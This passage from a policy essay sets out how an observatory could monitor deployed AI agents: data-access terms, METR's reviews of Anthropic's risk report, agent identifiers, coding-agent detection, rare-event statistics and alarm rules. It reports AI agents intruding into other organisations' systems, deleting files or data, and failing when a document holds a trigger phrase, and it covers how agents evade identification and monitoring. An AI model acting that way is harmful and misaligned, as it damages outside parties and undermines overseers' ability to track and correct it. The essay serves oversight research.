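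Agent developers would also have more reason to hide problems than the insurers in Sentinel do, because developers would be reporting on their own products, while the insurers report on drugs that other companies make. The common format would make honest answers comparable, but the observatory would still need a way to check that the answers are honest.

Small counts are a further difficulty because health data rules often require hiding them to protect patients. The US Medicare programme, for example, bars researchers from publishing counts from 1 to 10. The next table applies the same rule to four imaginary developers whose session numbers stay constant.

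| Developer | Monthly sessions | October incidents | Published | November incidents | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000,000 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 500,000 | 9 | hidden | 11 | 11 |
| C | 300,000 | 8 | hidden | 11 | 11 |
| D | 200,000 | 3 | hidden | 3 | hidden |
| Total | 3,000,000 | 60 | 40 | 65 | 62 |

Incidents rose by 8%, but the published total rose by 55% because two developers crossed the threshold. The problem gets worse when analysts divide the data by model version or tool type, and the rarest failures, which may be the most serious, disappear first.

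The coordinating centre could avoid most of this by receiving exact counts in confidence and publishing only the total. If it also published developers' individual counts, it would have to hide at least two, since readers could work out a single missing count by subtracting the others from the total. Another solution is to base the minimum on the number of customers in the data instead of the number of incidents, since three deletions among half a million sessions would rarely identify anyone.

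### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company can also let an outsider read material that it withholds from the public. Anthropic published a redacted version of its August 2026 *Risk Report* and gave the internal version to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. Because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

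People who read only the public version would therefore probably have overrated the monitoring and put too much trust in any incident counts based on it.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's report, without wider access to the company's records, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. Even so, a veto makes a series of reviews hard to interpret, because the public might never see the most critical ones.

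METR had better terms for its next review, which covered the risks of AI systems automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, reports that METR received extensive internal data and the private version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement about redactions. Four competing companies have therefore already accepted outside review with published statements about redactions, although for a pilot assessment rather than a permanent series.

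### Terms for an agent observatory

An agreement should start by listing the fields that companies must provide. Article 40 never defines "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by offering only predefined, aggregated datasets. For agents, the list should include permanent identifiers for the deployment and session, the versions of the model and harness, the tool and time of each call, the permissions in force, and any interruption by the user. The definitions also need testing. Before the first round, every company could count sessions and incidents in the same set of invented logs. Any differences in their counts would show where the wording was unclear.

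Companies should also report every change to a model, its instructions, its default settings or the way they record activity. Undisclosed changes, like those in the 2020 election project, would look like changes in users' or agents' behaviour. For most changes, companies need only give the exact date, which they can do on the day of release without revealing their plans to competitors. They should announce changes to logging in advance, perhaps by a month, so that the old and new methods can run side by side for one round.

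Keeping every log for years would intrude on users' privacy and be expensive, but deleting everything after 30 days would make it impossible to investigate most of what an observatory found. A company could keep a random one in 1,000 sessions for two years. With 10 million sessions a month, that would preserve 10,000 a month, enough to study ordinary use. But a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions would appear in the sample only about once a month, so the company should also keep every session that a user stopped or an automatic check flagged. Analysts could then weight the two groups to represent all sessions.

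To protect privacy and trade secrets, the agreement can set the method of access by how sensitive the data is. The company would send summaries to researchers but let them examine complete logs only in a secure environment. The delegated regulation describes such an environment, with an individual login for each researcher, records of who accessed what, and enough computing power for the work. Like donated logs, company logs include people who never agreed to take part, so staff should remove personal details before researchers see the text.

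The observatory's right to publish should not depend on its results. A company could have 30 days to point out personal data, security weaknesses or trade secrets, and an independent arbitrator could settle disputes, but the company should have no veto. The observatory should be free to say what kind of material the company removed and whether the conclusions depended on it, as METR did in November.

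A recent case supports a strong verification clause. When Anthropic disclosed the three intrusions into other organisations' systems in July 2026, it had not searched every relevant transcript. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found others from runs with internet access, and these contained a fourth intrusion (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. The company discovered the gaps in its first search because it had to prepare records for an outsider.

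An observatory could test for such gaps without waiting for an incident. It could open ordinary accounts, run 200 sessions that each include a harmless deletion, and later ask the company to count the deletions from those accounts. The company must not know about the accounts until its logs are final. If it found all 200, the observatory could be fairly confident that the company's records missed fewer than 1.5% of such deletions (3 ÷ 200). This would test whether the records are complete but not whether the company classifies difficult cases fairly, so an auditor should also draw a random sample directly from the stored logs.

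Finally, the agreement has to prevent a company's departure from distorting the series. Suppose a developer with 40% of all sessions has 1 incident per 1,000 sessions, while the others have 3. The overall rate is 2.2. If that developer leaves, the rate rises 36% to 3.0, even though no agent has changed. A year's notice would give the observatory time to publish a second series without that developer. The observatory should also keep the summaries it has already received, because otherwise a company could erase an unflattering trend by withdrawing them.

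### The companies' objections

Platforms fought the European rules by arguing that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly. Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell such data to paying customers. This exposes a double standard, but it doesn't show that sharing is safe. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's app collected data on millions of Facebook users, and the data ended up with a political consultancy. Secure environments and distributed queries are better replies because the raw data never leave the company.

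Requirements to keep data in a secure environment can be too strict when the data are already public. Democracy Reporting International (2025) told the Commission that researchers who meet the data protection requirements should be able to export such data and store them in their own secure systems. It cited YouTube, which lets approved researchers scrape its site. An agent observatory could likewise leave public code changes and tool registries outside the secure environment.

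AI developers could also object that the logs contain their customers' business secrets, which their contracts oblige them to protect. Distributed queries address much of this objection too, although keeping full logs for verification would probably require new contract terms. Small developers could reasonably object to the cost. An observatory could exempt them from monthly queries and survey a sample of them once a year, so that the estimates still include them.

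Companies may also fear that outsiders will use the data to criticise them. Metaxa and Engler respond that good evidence improves public debate and that companies which work with researchers stand to improve their reputations and products. That may be true for the industry as a whole, but the first company to publish a full incident count will probably look worse than rivals that publish nothing. A voluntary agreement could reduce this disadvantage if it took effect only once several large developers had signed and required them all to publish their figures on the same day. The developers with the worst records would still have the most reason to stay out, and only a legal duty would bring them in.

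## A design assembled from the cases

The table compares the eight cases. "Delay" is the time before a figure becomes usable.

| Case | Unit | Frame | Repetition | Exposure measure | Delay | Access | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza surveillance | clinic visit | volunteer clinics | weekly, mostly the same sites | all visits | 6–9 days | health agency | people who never see a doctor |
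| Stein's tool count | tool or server | GitHub and Smithery | two readings, four months apart | downloads | months | public | private and built-in tools |
| Anthropic's usage records | turn, session or tool call | one developer's traffic | irregular, with changing measures | turns, sessions or calls | weeks to months | the developer | one developer, labels by its own model |
| Incident databases | incident | news and submissions | continuous | none | days to years | public | publicity |
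| Loss of Control Observatory | incident | posts on X | continuous | none | days after a post | public | who posts, and when |
| Volunteer panels | person | people who answer adverts | continuous, with heavy attrition | recorded activity | weeks per study | approved academics | who agrees to join |
| Repeated questioning | answer to a fixed prompt | chosen prompts and products | hourly to fortnightly | prompts sent | hours to weeks | anyone with an account | artificial tasks |
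| EU researcher access | whatever the request names | very large platforms | one project at a time | company logs | up to 33 weeks or more | vetted researchers | smaller services |

Incident reports and usage records complement each other. A report can show how an agent came to delete a database, but not how many sessions passed without trouble. A developer can count the sessions but often can't see the damage. Probes and panels also complement each other, because probes keep the task fixed while a panel shows which tasks people give their agents.

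Other strengths conflict. Anthropic protects customers by grouping similar calls and dropping small groups, but this removes the detail needed to follow a deployment from month to month. Probes work best if developers have never seen the tasks, but outsiders need to see them to check a result, so an observatory could publish each task when it retires it. Keeping the same sources preserves the trend, while adding new ones improves coverage. An observatory could publish one series from the original sources and another that includes the new ones, though the results would be somewhat less clear.

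### What would let records be joined

Suppose a retailer's coding agent deletes a table of customer records. The model's developer has a record of the tool call, the retailer has a record of the repair, and an employee has posted a screenshot. Unless these three sources share an identifier, an observatory might count the deletion as three incidents.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) assesses three ways to make agents more visible: identifiers, which indicate that an agent is involved in an interaction; real-time monitoring, which flags problems as they occur; and activity logs, which record inputs and outputs for later study. Anyone designing an identifier has to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it points to a particular agent. The identifier could also link to an "agent card" that lists, for example, the underlying model, the available tools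 and the people responsible.

An observatory mainly needs identifiers and logs, since it counts events instead of stopping them. A panel needs a permanent deployment code and a separate version code. The observatory could add a session code, which a coordinating agent would pass to its helpers so that 100 helpers working on one repair count as one session.

If an agent used two developers' models, both developers would receive the same session code. They could attach the code to the incidents they report, and the observatory could then remove duplicates.

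Outsiders can't easily reconstruct sessions without such a code. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a documentation website may receive only one or two requests in an agent's whole session.

Logs also need a common format. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises records of how software runs, is developing shared names for model operations, agent steps and MCP calls. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still has the status "Development", and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release as of 21 August. Under the conventions, software that uses version 1.36.0 or earlier should keep that version by default. Two companies could therefore follow OpenTelemetry but use different names for the same field, so every log should include the version of the conventions it uses.

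A common log format is of little use if the logs aren't kept. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, tested Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents. The platform kept only recent logs and offered no way to search them. Its registry held more than 36,000 agents, but a search returned at most 10,000. Dey and Viradecha also consider it unresolved whether an agent created on Agentverse could prove its identity on another company's cloud.

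### Signed web traffic in 2026

Web Bot Auth is a draft standard that lets an agent identify itself to websites. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs its requests with the matching private key and includes the address in them, and the website fetches the public key to check the signature. The current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is dated 1 September.

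A valid signature proves only that somebody with the right key signed the request. Meunier and Major caution that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's identity, so a signature doesn't show that an AI took part either.

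Staufer and colleagues found that only one of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests at the end of 2025. Seven published stable names and network addresses that websites could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, now has a category for signed agents. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that these act for individual users, unlike a bot that works for one company. Google is testing signatures too, but *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that Google's agent signs only some requests, and advises websites to keep checking network addresses.

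Partial adoption of signing would distort a trend, as Cursor's switch to signed commits did. An observatory would need to know what share was signed in each period, and Google's guide doesn't give that figure.

### Privacy and evasion

The main privacy objection is that people increasingly act through agents, so a record of what an agent did is also a record of what its user did. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could abuse such records for surveillance. They recommend giving each party only the records and detail it needs, with summaries as the least intrusive form of access and identifiable logs as the most intrusive.

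A panel needs long-lived identifiers, which conflicts with Web Bot Auth's privacy advice. Meunier and Major advise against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers unless they are strictly necessary, because websites could use them to track an agent across the web. An observatory could avoid this by having deployers on the panel put their deployment codes only in their own logs and their requests to model developers, not in traffic to websites. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) suggests that agents identify themselves to websites as authorised without naming the person who authorised them.

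Evasion is harder to prevent. Anyone can run a downloadable model on their own hardware, where no developer can see it. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could notice very large deployments of this kind, but small ones would remain hidden. Websites can try to recognise unsigned agents by their technical "fingerprints", which *FP-Agent* (2026) studies, but the result is only a guess, and somebody would have to measure how often it is wrong. A missing signature is not evidence either way, since most web requests are unsigned.

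Many agents go unmarked even though no one is trying to hide them. In one mathematics project, AI wrote all 2,778 commits, but only 788 (28.4%) carried an agent's name or signature. _Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE_ (2026) explains that agents running on the developers' computers at first used the developers' own accounts by default. Identifiers will therefore undercount agents even where everyone is honest, so an observatory should use them alongside surveys.

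### A worked design for coding agents

Coding agents are the best place to start because much of their work is public and companies already log it. The observatory's basic unit would be a deployment, such as the coding agent that maintains one owner's online shop. The observatory would need six parts.

**A combined frame** uses several detection methods together, because any one of them can miss much of the activity. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories. Looking up Claude Code's own account found 28,154 commits, and adding the signatures in commit messages raised the total to 850,157. The paper also compared its results with a census of pull requests (proposed code changes). The commit search found only 37 of the 84,704 repositories that the census had identified as using OpenAI's Codex, while the census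 missed 79% of the repositories where the commit search found Claude Code.

The method of detection also affects what agents appear to do. Among changes with a recognisable type, new features made up 45% of pull requests by Devin, another coding agent, but only 21% of its direct commits. An observatory that tracked only pull requests or only direct commits would get the mix of work wrong.

The frame should therefore combine commits, pull requests and agents' settings files, though even together these are incomplete. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub repositories had adopted coding agents by February 2026, and described this estimate as more likely too low than too high because users can easily stop agents from leaving traces. To reach private projects, the observatory would add developers' lists of business customers and a random survey of firms.

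A deployer on two lists has two chances of selection. If the observatory draws 1 in 100 from one list and 1 in 50 from the other, the chance of being selected at least once is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or about 3%, so that deployer should represent about 34 deployers in the results. Somebody has to match the lists to find out which deployers are on both.

**A rotating panel.** The panel would have 1,200 deployers, with 150 replaced each quarter, so each would stay for two years unless it dropped out. Software on each deployer's own computers would record tool calls, interruptions and version changes, and send summaries.

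**Matched developer summaries.** Each month, developers would run the same query on their own records. For panel members, the observatory could compare the results with the panel's logs. If the logs contained 30,000 sessions and the developers' records of the same deployments contained 27,000, the developers' count would be missing a tenth of the sessions.

**Weekly probes.** The observatory would run 200 tasks a week on each of the five most used products. At the $2 a run assumed earlier, this would cost $104,000 a year.

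The observatory would have an **incident channel** where anyone could submit a report, ideally with a session code so that an investigator could request the log. It would not use the number of reports to measure how often agents fail.

**A public log of changes in method.** Khosravani and Mockus searched for the phrase "Generated by Replit" and matched 385,668 commits in a snapshot from December 2024 but only 4 in one from October 2025. A corrected search found 312,705 in the later snapshot. Without a public record of the correction, a reader could mistake a change in wording for the collapse of a product.

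### How many sessions a rare event requires

If each session independently has a probability $p$ of an incident, the chance of seeing none in $n$ sessions is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 sessions without an incident. Even one incident raises the requirement considerably.

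| Confirmed incidents | 95% upper limit | Sessions needed to rule out 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ *n* | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ *n* | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ *n* | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ *n* | 780,000 |

An agent whose incident rate is below the limit can still fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 200,000 sessions, there is only a 22% chance that 300,000 sessions will contain no incident. If the observatory detects only 60% of incidents, the test requires 500,000 sessions with none detected, rather than 300,000.

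Suppose each deployer runs 25 sessions a week. A panel of 50 deployers would collect 65,000 sessions a year, enough to rule out a rate above about 1 in 22,000 if nothing went wrong in any of them. It would take 4.6 years to reach 300,000 sessions, and the products would have changed completely by then. The panel of 1,200 would reach 300,000 in ten weeks.

Collecting more sessions from the same deployers may not be enough, because incidents may be concentrated in a few deployers outside the panel. Suppose one deployer in 1,000 has a dangerous configuration that causes an incident in 1% of its sessions, and no other deployer has incidents. The overall rate is 1 in 100,000 sessions. A panel of 50 deployers has a 95% chance of including none with that configuration, however long it runs. A panel of 1,200 still has a 30% chance, and reducing that to 5% takes about 3,000 deployers.

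A developer with 10 million sessions a month could supply 300,000 of them in a day. The observatory should therefore estimate the rarest events from developers' summaries and use the panel to check whether those summaries are complete. With either source, people would have to check an automatic classifier's flags, since false alarms would far outnumber incidents this rare.

### What happens after an alarm

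Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, divide the upkeep of agent systems into monitoring, anomaly detection, finding the root cause and resolution. An observatory can detect a change and look for its cause, but only the people who run the product can fix it. Its rules for responding to an alarm could be as follows:

1. Within one working day, the analyst on duty checks for late data, changed logging and recent entries in the log of methods.
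2. Within a week, a second analyst tests the result on new evidence, using a threshold set in advance.
3. The developer then has a week to correct factual errors and offer an explanation, but cannot block publication.
4. Within three weeks of the alarm, the observatory publishes the result and the developer's reply. It also lists alarms that it could not confirm.

Suppose an agent normally deletes a file unnecessarily in 2% of probes, or 4 of 200, and one week it does so in 12 of 200. The second analyst runs 400 new probes, at a cost of $800, and confirms the change if at least 16 include such a deletion. An unchanged agent would reach 16 less than 1% of the time, while one whose rate had risen to 6% would do so about 97% of the time.

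Other alarms need different evidence. A rise in the panel data should also appear in the developers' summaries, or among panel members who kept the same product throughout. A serious incident needs a log or another original record, and a second report that repeats the first doesn't count. If the sources disagree, the observatory should publish the disagreement instead of averaging their results.

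If an agent has harmed an outside organisation or is about to, the observatory should tell that organisation the same day rather than wait three weeks. If publication would expose an unfixed security weakness, the observatory could name the affected product and report the size of the problem on schedule, but withhold the method for up to 90 days.

### Who should run it

| Host | Legal power | Independence | Funding | Trust |
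|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | could gain a right to data by law | strong from companies, weaker from ministers | public, but open to cuts | users may fear surveillance, and companies enforcement |
| University consortium | only general research-access laws | strong if companies don't fund it | often short grants | high among researchers |
| Independent non-profit | relies on agreements | depends on donors and data terms | donations and contracts | depends on its record |
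| Industry body | can bind only its members by contract | weak | steady fees | high among companies, low among critics |

The main argument for a government host is its legal power. Without access to company records, an observatory can study only the traces that agents leave in public. Bollinger and colleagues sort infrastructure traces into closed, semi-open and open-source tiers, and an outside host would need agreements to study the closed tier. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that government agencies should promote agent identifiers and work with developers to understand how agents behave.

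European law already requires some companies to monitor their systems after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Article 72 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, and a commitment in the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that periodic reports are generally enough to meet the Act's duties to update risk assessments and documents, and may not be enough for regulators to follow what agents do. It calls for continuing visibility, and for regulators with the staff and technical systems to use it. A government host would need that staff and those systems to analyse the data it had a right to.

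The best arrangement is probably to separate the power to collect data from the power to publish it. A law would require large developers to answer the monthly queries, and a university consortium would run the observatory and publish on fixed dates, without needing approval from a minister or a company. Public money, or a levy on developers paid into a fund they don't control, could fund the observatory for at least five years at a time. Until such a law exists, an independent non-profit could start with the panel, the probes and whatever summaries developers agree to provide. An industry body could help standardise logs, but it should not decide what counts as an incident.

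### Surveillance, gaming and disclosure

A panel that records agents could easily become a way to monitor employees. A manager might want to know which programmer interrupts the agent least or leaves it running overnight. The observatory should never give employers results about individual staff, and its contracts should forbid deployers from using its software to monitor staff. Full logs should stay with the deployer wherever possible, so that a court or government agency can't obtain them from the observatory.

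Developers can also game published measures. Suppose a product has 10 incidents in 10,000 sessions. If its developer redefines a session so that each old one becomes two, the incident rate halves although the product is no safer. A developer could also reduce interruptions by making the stop button harder to find. The observatory should define a session itself, publish rates per tool call and per deployment as well as per session, and keep some of its probes secret. Large differences between a product's public measures and the panel's findings would be a reason to audit the product.

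Accurate results can also help attackers. If the observatory reports that an agent deletes files whenever a document contains a certain phrase, attackers can use that phrase to trigger the failure. The observatory could give the phrase to the developer immediately and tell the public only how often the failure occurs and which versions it affects. Deployers need that information to decide whether to switch the agent off. A 90-day limit on withholding the phrase would stop developers from citing security to keep it secret indefinitely.
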